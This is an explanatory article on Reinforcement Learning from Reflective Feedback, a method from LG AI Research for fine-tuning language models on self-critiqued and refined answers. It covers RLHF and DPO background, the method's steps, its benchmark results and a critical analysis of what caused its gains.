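# Reinforcement Learning from Reflective Feedback (RLRF): training language models on their own critiqued and refined answers

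## What RLRF is and the problem it was built to solve

Reinforcement Learning from Reflective Feedback (RLRF) is a method for fine-tuning a large language model, or training it further, to improve its answers. The model answers the same question several times, and a feedback model criticises each answer and rates it against written criteria such as factuality or logical correctness. The language model then rewrites its most promising answer with the criticism in its prompt. The rated answers, both original and rewritten, become the examples for fine-tuning.

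Kyungjae Lee, Dasol Hwang, Sunghyun Park, Youngsoo Jang and Moontae Lee of LG AI Research, the AI laboratory of the South Korean LG group, published the method on 21 March 2024 in *Reinforcement Learning from Reflective Feedback (RLRF)*. They tried it on Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. They report that it raised scores for factual accuracy and school mathematics, where training on ordinary preference scores did not. (The abbreviation also stands for an unrelated method, reinforcement learning from rendering feedback, which Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025).)

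### Training on human preferences

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. Pretraining alone does not make it a good assistant, so developers have usually followed it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) sets out the standard method, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote sample answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

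From such pairs the team trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the scores apart in the right direction. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so a score of 3 has no fixed meaning such as "correct". Nor does the annotator's reason for preferring one answer appear anywhere in the data.

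In the last step the language model, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm named PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. There is a catch. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and a policy under pressure to score well can wander off into text that gets high scores for bad reasons. So the policy maximises a reward with a penalty for drift:

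$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty lowers the reward by about 0.3 points for an answer that is 20 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the KL penalty its name. The reference model is usually the instruction-tuned model that training started from, though the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint can also be used.

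All this requires training several models and sampling from one of them throughout. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the loss does not need a separate reward model, because the reward can be written in terms of the policy that would be optimal for it under the penalty. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) therefore trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. RLRF uses DPO for its final stage.

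### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023 two groups published evidence that this kind of tuning changes how a model comes across but might add little to what it can do. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. Under this hypothesis, a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches it which formats to use when it talks to people.

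If that were true, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning or preference data. Crowd workers compared its answers with those of other systems on 300 test prompts. They judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had gone through RLHF, in 65%. These results fit the hypothesis, but the study measured whether people liked the answers, and tone and layout count for a lot in that kind of test.

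Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence in the answers themselves. They had the tuned model Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 prompts. For each token in its answers, they gave the untuned base model the preceding text and checked how highly it ranked that token. The base model ranked the tuned model's token first in 77.7% of positions and in its top three in 92.2%. The shifted tokens, those ranked below the top three, were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank", "Remember" and words of apology or refusal. Factual content appeared mostly at unshifted positions. Two other pairs of base and tuned models showed similarly few shifts.

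The token count is striking, but it gives equal weight to tokens that differ in importance. The base model was also given the tuned model's preceding words as context. Lin and colleagues found the biggest shifts near the start of a response, so a few early tokens may steer everything that follows. In arithmetic, a single changed digit determines whether the answer is right.

Lee and colleagues applied these studies to preference training, but neither study isolates it. Zhou and colleagues used no preference training, and two of the three tuned models that Lin and colleagues examined had learned only by imitation. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that the hypothesis never had a precise definition. They restate it as a claim about how short a program can be and still bring a pretrained model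 up to a given level of performance. In early 2024, the hypothesis made Lee and colleagues suspicious of preference training. They asked why it would change style but not ability, and settled on two causes.

### Underspecified preferences

One overall score does not identify what the policy should improve. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a two-sentence answer about boiling water at high altitude. One sentence wrongly claims that the water takes longer to boil there, and the other correctly gives the lower boiling point. A preference-based reward model gives the whole answer a single, mildly negative score. Separate scores for each sentence penalize the false one for its factual error, reward the true one, and credit both for relevance. Wu and colleagues also found that annotators agreed more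 often about specific kinds of error than about which answer was better overall.

Annotators may not even agree with themselves about overall quality. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected feedback on the same answers in two forms, as ratings from 1 to 7 and as choices between two answers. When the ratings were converted into choices, the two forms disagreed in 58% of the comparisons made by humans. This figure overstates the problem, because it includes cases where the ratings tied but the direct comparison produced a winner, and the disputed pairs tended to be close. Still, some of the disagreement had a pattern, with people in some comparisons rating the denser answer higher but choosing the more accurate one when they saw the two side by side. Overall preference is far from pure noise (the InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the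 time), but agreement on which answer is better does not show which qualities made people prefer it.

Lee and colleagues tested this diagnosis by sampling answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and comparing the scores their preference-based reward model gave to correct and incorrect solutions. The scores did not separate the two. In the same test on short biographies, "contrary to our expectations", the scores did separate more factual answers from less factual ones. The evidence therefore supports the diagnosis better for mathematics than for factuality. Even for mathematics, it is not the only possible explanation. A reward model may fail because it cannot solve the problem, however clearly the criterion is specified, and the feedback model that did distinguish correct solutions had the human solution in its prompt.

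RLRF addresses this problem with a feedback model that draws on eight written aspects, including factuality, logical correctness, completeness and readability. For a general instruction, the model picks the three most relevant aspects, comments on the response for each, and rates each as 1 (success), 0 (moderate) or -1 (failure). For a known type of task, Lee and colleagues fix a single aspect in advance, using logical correctness for mathematics and factuality for biographies.

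Training models with rewards that break quality into written criteria has since become common. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists these "rubric" rewards as one of the main kinds of reinforcement learning for language models, alongside RLHF and rewards that a program can verify, as in mathematics and coding. It also notes that rubric rewards depend strongly on the quality of the judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, criticizes single scores for collapsing several dimensions of quality into one. But it also cites a proof that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some true reward function that the set misses completely. RLRF's eight aspects are such a set, so RLRF reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

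### Restricted exploration

A policy can learn to favour a better answer only if the training data contains one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are around $10^{901}$ possible answers of 200 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. RLHF methods commonly use temperature sampling to search for varied answers. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. Dividing those scores by a temperature above 1 before converting them to probabilities makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen.

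This randomness acts on one token at a time. It easily changes the wording of an answer, but a model that has misunderstood a problem will mostly restate the same misunderstanding. The problem persists. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds that temperature sampling "does not systematically encourage structural or deep exploration".

RLRF addresses this problem by having the policy refine its own answers. The policy first samples a batch of answers as usual, and the preference-based reward model selects the one with the highest score. The policy then receives the question, that answer and written feedback on it, and samples a set of new answers. These are still random samples from the same policy, but including the feedback in the prompt makes answers that fix a named fault more likely. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in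 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a related approach, training a model to refine its answers and using the refinements to guide exploration.

The old reward model still selects which answer to refine, even on mathematics, where Lee and colleagues found its scores uninformative. Their evidence for refinement as the solution is also mixed. When they varied the number of first answers, feedback texts and refinements separately, more first answers helped most on Just-Eval, a general test set of 1,000 instructions that Lin and colleagues had built. On that test, at least, plain random sampling could still produce improvements.

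### What "reflective" and "reinforcement learning" mean here

The feedback model in RLRF is a frozen copy of M0, the policy as it stood before RLRF training. In that narrow sense, the model improves by reflecting on its own mistakes, as the name suggests. But Lee and colleagues had trained M0 to criticise using feedback written by GPT-4, a much stronger model.

The feedback model is also often shown the right answer. Its prompt includes a human solution for mathematics problems and the abstract of the person's Wikipedia article for biographies. Mathematics and biography prompts make up about 20,000 of the 80,000 in the fine-tuning stage, and they cover the two abilities on which the paper bases its case. Without the Wikipedia text, the feedback model was poor at detecting factual errors.

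One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. A word problem asks how much snow Boston has after several snowfalls and a thaw. The correct answer is 6 + 8 − 2 + 12 = 24 inches, or 2 feet, but M0 answered 5 feet. The feedback included the whole calculation and its result. The selected refinement gives the answer as 2 feet, but its working computes 6 + 8 − 2 as 16, reaches a total of 28 inches, and then equates 28 inches with 2 feet. The final answer came from the feedback, but the reasoning did not improve to match, which is a problem in an example meant to teach a model mathematics.

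In the RLRF experiments, all the answers and their ratings are collected before an update begins, and DPO then trains the policy on a fixed set of pairs. In reinforcement learning, the policy usually keeps writing new answers during training and adjusts to the score of each. Rafailov and colleagues call DPO "RL-free", while Lee and colleagues call it a representative reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. Lee and colleagues partly make up for the lack of feedback within a round by repeating the cycle. M0 writes the answers used to train M1, and M1 then writes new ones to train M2. They stopped after two rounds because of the computation required, and they suggest that future work try an online version of DPO, which would collect feedback during training.

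## How to run RLRF step by step

RLRF needs a policy that can revise an answer in response to criticism, a feedback model to write the criticism, and a reward model. Lee and colleagues built all three from Llama-2-13b-chat on 16 A100 GPUs with 40 GB of memory each.

### Step 1: Prepare the models

To save computation, Lee and colleagues trained a single model, M0, to do the work of both the policy and the feedback model.

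| Model | Examples | What the model sees | What it learns to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 100,000 | An instruction | An answer, from public instruction datasets |
| M0 | 23,000 | An instruction, an answer and feedback | GPT-4's refinement |
| M0 | 30,000 | A general instruction and an answer | GPT-4's criticism and ratings |
| M0 | 9,000 | A mathematics problem, an answer and the correct solution | GPT-4's criticism and rating |
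| M0 | 8,000 | A biography request, an answer and a reference text | GPT-4's criticism and rating |
| Reward model | 550,000 | Two answers to the same prompt | A higher score for the preferred one |
| Reward model | 23,000 | Two answers to a mathematics or biography prompt | A higher score for GPT-4's answer |

Llama-2-13b-chat wrote the answers that GPT-4 criticised, so the feedback model was trained on the kinds of mistakes it would later evaluate. Training on the 23,000 refinements teaches the policy to revise an answer using criticism in its prompt.

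The reward model is a separate copy of Llama-2-13b-chat with a classifier on top that converts the model's internal state at the last token into one number. Lee and colleagues trained it on 550,000 general pairs of answers from public datasets and 23,000 pairs they made themselves. Each of the 23,000 pairs a GPT-4 answer with a deliberately bad one, produced by adding distracting context.

GPT-4 wrote about 93,000 of the training texts: 47,000 criticisms, 23,000 refinements and 23,000 preferred answers. Anyone repeating the method without a stronger model would need another source for these texts.

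### Step 2: Write the criteria

The feedback model's prompt contains a rubric for each of the eight aspects. The top rating is demanding for most of them:

| Aspect | What earns a 1 |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Complete and accurate knowledge, fully supported by evidence or citations |
| Logical correctness | Flawless, efficient reasoning that covers edge cases |
| Metacognition | Declining an unclear instruction and stating the model's own limits |
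| Insightfulness | Surprising and original ideas |
| Completeness | As much detail as possible, with several examples |
| Comprehension | Meeting every requirement, with nothing irrelevant |
| Readability | Clear organisation that is easy to follow |
| Harmlessness | No biased or dangerous content, and an explicit statement of possible risks |

For logical correctness, an answer gets 0 if it is generally sound but has minor errors or inefficiencies that a small edit would fix, and −1 if it needs substantial revision. Lee and colleagues chose three levels over the more common 5- or 10-point scales because they wanted the model to judge whether an answer meets a standard.

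For a general instruction, the feedback model rates only the three most relevant aspects, so that a poem, for example, doesn't lose marks for lacking citations. The model explains why it chose those aspects and ends with the ratings in a fixed format that a program can read.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asked the model to impersonate various philosophers. M0 agreed and asked which ones the user had in mind. The feedback model chose to rate this answer on insightfulness, comprehension and readability, and gave it −1, 0 and 0, partly because it named no philosophers. The refined answer offered Socrates, Plato, Kant and the existentialists, with a topic for most of them. It is livelier, but the original was a reasonable reply to a vague request, and −1 for insightfulness seems harsh.

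For mathematics and biographies, the prompt instead contains the rubric for one fixed aspect, along with the reference.

### Step 3: Sample answers and refine one

For each prompt, the policy samples $n = 10$ answers. The feedback model critiques and rates each answer, and the reward model scores it. The answer with the highest reward goes on to the next step, even if another answer has better ratings.

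The policy then uses the feedback on that answer to sample $m = 20$ refinements. Its instructions are to keep the revision simple and not to apologise for the earlier mistake. This matters because training later presents the refinement as a direct reply to the original prompt, without the earlier mistake. The feedback and reward models assess the refinements in the same way as the first answers.

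Lee and colleagues used 60,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, plus 10,000 mathematics problems and 10,000 biography requests. With 30 answers to each prompt, a round produces up to

$$80{,}000 \times (10 + 20) = 2.4 \text{ million answers}$$

and as many feedback texts. For a rough idea of the cost, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, sampled about 35,000 mathematics solutions per hour on one A100 with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 2.4 million answers would take 69 GPU-hours. Doubling this for a 13-billion-parameter model, and again for the feedback, gives about 270 GPU-hours, or 17 hours on 16 GPUs. The true figure depends on the length of the texts and the software. Lee and colleagues give the cost of sampling as their reason for stopping at 30 answers per prompt.

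Two thirds of those answers are refinements because Lee and colleagues got the best results with 10 first answers and 20 refinements when they compared that split with 15 of each and with 20 first answers and 10 refinements, using part of the training data. More first answers had helped most on Just-Eval in a separate experiment, although it varied one kind of text at a time and generated only one of each of the others. Extra feedback texts made little difference in that experiment, so RLRF generates only one per answer.

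Both results can be right. Generating several first answers instead of one gives the reward model a choice, and ten answers may already provide much of that benefit. The experiment also used general instructions, for which the feedback model has no reference.

Later work gives some support to using more compute on first answers. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that independent answers did better than the same number of answers from chains of revisions on competition mathematics and coding. Longer prompts did not seem to be the reason, since adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost unchanged. The revisions explored less, and sometimes repeated the previous solution word for word.

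*ReAPO* (2026) found that whether independent attempts or retries work better depends on the number of samples. On a mathematics competition, independent attempts did slightly better when samples were very few, but retrying after a failed check matched the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts with about 1.7 times fewer samples. RLRF's 30 answers are closer to the small end of this range. However, RLRF's feedback in mathematics often contains the correct solution, and neither study gave the model such feedback, so the case for changing the split is stronger for general instructions.

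### Step 4: Turn the ratings into pairs

An answer is positive only if the feedback model gives it a 1 on every rated aspect. All other answers are negative. The reward model ranks the positive answers, and the top $k$ become preferred answers. Lee and colleagues do not report $k$. Each preferred answer is paired with a randomly chosen negative answer. Prompts with no positive answer are not used in that round.

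Suppose that 4 of a prompt's 30 answers are positive and that $k = 2$. The table shows those four and two of the 26 negatives, with invented ratings and rewards:

| Answer | Completeness | Comprehension | Readability | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.9 | Preferred |
| Refinement 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 | Preferred |
| First answer 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | Positive but unused |
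| Refinement 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Positive but unused |
| Refinement 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.1 | May be drawn as a negative |
| First answer 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.6 | May be drawn as a negative |

Refinement 15 and first answer 9 are equally likely to be drawn as negatives, even though refinement 15 has the highest reward and falls just short on one aspect, while first answer 9 fails on every aspect. If 20 of the 26 negatives were near misses like refinement 15, about three quarters of the pairs would contrast two good answers.

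Such pairs teach the policy little. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sampled 200 answers per prompt and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs from different parts of the reward range. When the preferred answer was two standard deviations above the average reward and the rejected answer was one above, the model's length-corrected win rate on a general instruction test was 34.63%. With the same preferred answer and a rejected answer two standard deviations below the average, the win rate rose to 48.18%. Always using the worst answer as the rejected one scored about 3 points lower than the best pairing. But even the weak pairs did not make the model worse than it was before DPO.

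The rule also removes the hardest prompts, since they are the least likely to produce a positive. Tong and colleagues examined a mathematics dataset built by sampling equally for every problem and keeping only correct answers. It contained no new solution for 51.1% of the hardest problems in the MATH training set. The loss was smaller on GSM8K, where most problems are easier. To reduce this loss, they continue sampling on hard problems until they have enough correct solutions or reach a limit. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an example schedule of 2 attempts at every problem, 10 at those still unsolved, and 100 at those that remain.

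RLRF generates 30 answers for every prompt, whatever its difficulty. Its reference solutions should keep some hard problems from dropping out of the training data, because feedback that includes the solution makes a correct final answer more likely. The easiest prompts can drop out too, because if all 30 answers are positive, there is no negative answer to pair them with.

### A flawed answer among the positives

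The quality of the preferred answers matters more than the choice of rejected ones. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied each separately in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. With the best preferred answers, a length-corrected general score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 as the quality of the rejected answers changed. With the worst rejected answers, improving the preferred ones raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. Choosing rejected answers at random is therefore a tolerable shortcut, but mistakes in preferred answers are more serious.

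The Boston snow problem, whose correct answer is 2 feet, shows how one could get in. M0 made several mistakes in reaching its answer of 5 feet. It converted the second day's 8 inches to 0.67 feet, then gave the depth after the melt as 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.34 feet, which leaves out both the first day's half foot and the melting. It correctly worked out that the last snowfall was 1 foot, but then wrote 1.34 + 1 = 5.

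The feedback model rated this −1 for logical correctness and supplied the correct calculation. The selected refinement then gave the right final answer, but it wrongly calculated 6 + 8 − 2 as 16 and treated 28 inches as 2 feet.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) calls this kind of error a miracle step, in which invalid or disconnected working is suddenly followed by the correct result. Under RLRF's pairing rule, the refinement could become a preferred answer only if the feedback model gave it a 1 for logical correctness. The RLRF paper does not print that rating, but a feedback model with the solution in its prompt could easily make this mistake. It can see in one step that the final answer matches the reference, but to find the error it has to check each line of arithmetic. It also has the same weights as M0, the model that wrote 1.34 + 1 = 5,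 so it may also miss the error.

Its training may not have prepared it for this case either. It was trained to criticise ordinary answers from Llama-2-13b-chat, which was not given the solution. In those answers, wrong working usually leads to a wrong result, so the final answer is a good sign of whether the working is correct. Once the policy has been given feedback containing the result, it can give the right answer even if its working is wrong. A program that recalculates each line would have caught both errors in the snow answer. Removing the final result from the feedback would make copying harder, though the policy would probably solve fewer problems.

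Biographies carry a similar risk. In another of the paper's examples, feedback on a biography of the actress Jacqueline MacInnes Wood corrected the year she began her best-known role and listed some omissions. The refinement fixed these points but also added a television hosting job that the feedback had not mentioned. A short Wikipedia abstract may not be enough to check additions like this.

### Step 5: Train the policy and repeat

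DPO trains the policy on the finished pairs. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, after also trying 0.01 and 0.5. Their learning rate started at $2 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of the rate they had used to train M0.

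At the start of the first round, the policy and the reference model are the same. Both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$ for every pair. Suppose that training then changes the probabilities of one pair as follows (the figures are invented, and tiny because each is a product over many tokens):

| Answer | Reference model | Policy | Policy ÷ reference |
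|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | $1 \times 10^{-40}$ | $2 \times 10^{-39}$ | 20 |
| Rejected | $1 \times 10^{-38}$ | $5 \times 10^{-40}$ | 0.05 |

The logarithms of the two ratios are about 3 and −3, so the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times 3 - 0.1 \times (-3)\big) = -\log \sigma(0.6) \approx 0.44$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the same change would reduce the loss to about 0.05, so further change could lower it only slightly. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

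Lee and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, rejection sampling (RS), which fine-tunes the policy to imitate the positive answers and ignores the negatives. RS needs no reference model or $\beta$. They used it in the first round, both alone and followed by a round of DPO.

The feedback model stays the same when M1 replaces M0 as the policy for the second round. This keeps the standard consistent across rounds, but the feedback model does not get better at judging as the policy improves at mathematics.

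The policy's average answer length on Just-Eval grew from 184 tokens to 189 after the first round of DPO and 195 after the second. The completeness rubric likely contributed, because it rewards as much detail as possible and gives −1 to a "decent response" with limited breadth and depth. DPO encourages longer answers whenever the preferred ones tend to be longer than the rejected ones (*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, 2026).

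DPO can also magnify a small difference. Pan and colleagues show that, at the optimum, DPO multiplies an answer's probability under the reference model by a factor proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of finding that answer among the preferred and rejected ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10. An answer that is 10% more common among the preferred ones gets a factor of $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the formula may help explain why one round of RS, which only imitates the positives, left the average length almost unchanged at 183 tokens.

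The growth is only about 6%, and the final answers are still shorter than the 201 tokens that Llama-2-13b-chat averaged before any of this training. Correcting for the growth could do more harm than good. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, adding a length penalty to DPO shortened the answers but gave worse results than plain DPO, particularly in mathematics and coding.

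## Does it improve capability beyond style

Lee and colleagues tested their models on general instructions, short biographies and school mathematics. The general-instruction test, Just-Eval, takes its instructions from five older collections, two of which test whether a model will help with something harmful. GPT-4 scores each answer out of 5 for helpfulness, factuality, depth, clarity, engagement and safety.

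The biography test used FActScore, the percentage of an answer's factual claims that are correct. It covered 200 people from Wikipedia who were not among the 10,000 in the training prompts. The mathematics test measured accuracy on the GSM8K test set, with no worked examples or request for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt.

They also trained two reward-only baselines, which had no feedback model and therefore no ratings or refinements. The preferred answer was the one the reward model scored highest among the policy's first answers, and the rejected answer was a random first answer.

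| Model | Just-Eval average | Factuality | Depth | Engagement | FActScore | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 4.45 | 4.24 | 4.02 | 4.37 | 65.30 | 43.14 |
| M0 | 4.60 | 4.51 | 4.17 | 4.50 | 70.79 | 41.77 |
| M1 (RS) | 4.65 | 4.54 | 4.24 | 4.58 | 72.20 | 47.84 |
| M1 (DPO) | 4.66 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 78.50 | 47.92 |
| M2 (RS, then DPO) | 4.64 | 4.55 | 4.23 | 4.55 | 76.30 | 51.02 |
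| M2 (DPO twice) | 4.63 | 4.52 | 4.24 | 4.54 | 79.30 | 49.66 |
| Reward-only RS | 4.63 | 4.49 | 4.23 | 4.61 | 69.10 | 39.27 |
| Reward-only DPO | 4.62 | 4.53 | 4.19 | 4.52 | 70.79 | 41.09 |

The factuality, depth and engagement scores are parts of Just-Eval. They come from the paper's appendix because the main table lists the depth score again as the factuality score for three larger comparison models.

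### The case for RLRF

One round of RLRF with DPO raised FActScore by 7.7 points and GSM8K accuracy by 6.2. Reward-only DPO did not change FActScore and lowered GSM8K accuracy by 0.7. A change in tone can't correct a wrong answer, so at least the mathematics gain goes beyond style.

Reward-only RS comes closest to the superficial alignment that Lee and colleagues suspected. It had the highest engagement score in the table, but its scores for factuality, FActScore and mathematics all fell below M0's.

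Some of these differences could be chance. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so the standard error of the difference between M0 and M1 is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.418 \times 0.582}{1319} + \frac{0.479 \times 0.521}{1319}} \approx 0.019$$

or 1.9 percentage points. A difference therefore needs to be larger than about 3.8 points to stand out at the usual 95% level. Both first-round gains pass easily. The second-round gains (3.2 points after RS and 1.7 after DPO) do not, and neither do the losses of the reward-only models. Because every model answered the same problems, the true margin is probably a little narrower. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out variation between training runs, and Lee and colleagues report no repeat runs.

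Lee and colleagues give no spread for FActScore. If scores for individual biographies had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error would be about 3.9 points. The gain from the first DPO round would exceed that margin, but the 1.4-point gain from the first RS round would not. The DPO gains also persisted when they varied $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5, with FActScore between 77.4 and 81.8 and GSM8K accuracy between 45.9% and 47.9%.

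The mathematics result fits the earlier finding that the reward model gave similar scores to correct and incorrect GSM8K solutions, while the feedback model distinguished them when given the human solution. If a reward model's scores don't separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, training on those scores is unlikely to produce more correct solutions.

This is good evidence about the reward model used, but it may not apply to all preference scores. The distracting context in the bad half of that model's mathematics training pairs could have let it identify the better answer without checking the arithmetic.

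The same explanation fails for biographies, because the reward model could tell the 30% of answers with the highest FActScores from the 30% with the lowest. The feedback model needed the Wikipedia text to do so, and without it did worst on the least factual answers. Yet training on the reward model's choices didn't improve FActScore, so the baseline must have lacked something else. The missing part may have been refinements, which could supply more accurate biographies than the policy wrote unaided.

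### What caused the gains

RLRF differs from the reward-only baselines in its criteria, reference answers and refinements, and Lee and colleagues did not remove these one at a time. The reference answers could account for much of the gain, since they improve the ratings and can pass correct answers to the policy.

General instructions have no references, so Just-Eval is the closest available test of criteria and refinements alone. RLRF's advantage there is slight. M1 (DPO) scored 0.04 points above reward-only DPO, and the second DPO round scored 4.63, the same as reward-only RS. M1 scored 0.21 points above Llama-2-13b-chat, but 0.15 of that gain was already present in M0, before RLRF began.

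Two further experiments would separate the causes. One would keep the feedback model's filter but replace the 20 refinements with 20 more first answers. The other would remove only the references from the feedback prompts.

The tests also closely resemble the training. The mathematics prompts came from GSM8K and MATH, and the biography requests used the same kind of prompt about different people. Just-Eval includes some other mathematics, but every model's score there is a multiple of 1/16, which suggests only about 16 questions. M0 averaged 4.00 on them, M1 (DPO) 3.88 and M2 (DPO twice) 4.06, so the highest and lowest totals differ by only three points across 16 answers. A test on unfamiliar tasks, such as physics problems or summaries of long documents, would show whether the policy had learned something more general.

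One general question in the paper is about when Canada was colonised. M0 listed Jamestown, which is in Virginia, as a Canadian settlement. M2 left out Jamestown and correctly dated the settlement at Quebec to 1608, but it dated the founding of Cuper's Cove to 1621 instead of 1610.

FActScore also has a weakness. It measures precision, so a model can raise its score without learning any new facts. Suppose a biography makes 30 claims and 21 are correct, for a score of 70%. If the model leaves out four doubtful claims, three of them false, then 20 of the remaining 26 are correct and the score rises to 77%.

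Lee and colleagues do not report how many claims each model made, so the size of this effect is unknown. The factuality rubric requires complete knowledge, which should discourage short answers. The refined biography of Jacqueline MacInnes Wood added new credits but dropped four others that the feedback had not mentioned.

Similar selectiveness probably explains much of the gain, though. The 200 test people were not in the training prompts, so training had little chance to teach facts about them, yet M2 (DPO twice) scored 79.3, slightly above GPT-3.5's 79.0. The policy more likely became better at choosing which claims to make, which is a useful improvement beyond style but is different from gaining knowledge.

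### Filtering by the known answer

A much simpler way to use the human solutions for mathematics is to sample many answers and keep those that reach the right result. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues had already tried this on Llama-2-13B, the pretrained model behind Llama-2-13b-chat, in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023).

Researchers first fine-tuned a pretrained model on GSM8K's roughly 7,500 human solutions, reaching 50.0% accuracy. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from the tuned model. A program discarded those with a wrong final answer or a wrong calculation, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. Fine-tuning the original pretrained model on the enlarged dataset gave 54.8%. Pooling samples from four models raised this to 55.4%.

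The best RLRF model reached 51.0%, about the same as training on the human solutions alone. The comparison is uneven because Yuan and colleagues trained models to specialize in one kind of problem, while M2 remained a general assistant. But their method needed neither written criticism nor text from GPT-4, and its calculation check would have rejected the flawed refinement of the snow problem. To show that criticism helps in mathematics, RLRF would have to outperform this filter with the same starting model and prompts.

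Yuan and colleagues also tested revision. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to turn a sampled solution into the human one, then had it revise answers at test time, but accuracy rose only from 35.90% to 36.09%. Training on more sampled solutions per problem made the results worse, although choosing the samples that differed most from the human solution helped. Their model received no written feedback, so this is only weak evidence against RLRF's refinements.

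### Learning from a copy that has seen the solution

RLRF's feedback model is a copy of M0 with access to solutions that the policy will not have later. In 2026, researchers studied a similar method called on-policy self-distillation. A student model answers a problem. A frozen copy of it, the teacher, also receives the solution and computes next-token probabilities at each point in the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The critical review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) counts more than two hundred works on the method.

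Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, examined this question in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They picked difficult MATH problems that a model had failed in all 12 attempts. Putting the solution in the 4-billion-parameter teacher's prompt raised its success rate from 1% to 64%. But when they audited the improved answers from the three models, only 45.7% were self-contained, and a third closely reproduced the supplied solution. In a second audit on a different problem set, 87.5% were self-contained.

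Most GSM8K problems are easier than those in the first audit, so copying may have affected fewer of RLRF's refinements. The risk of copying is greatest for problems the policy can't solve alone, which are also the ones where a reference helps most.

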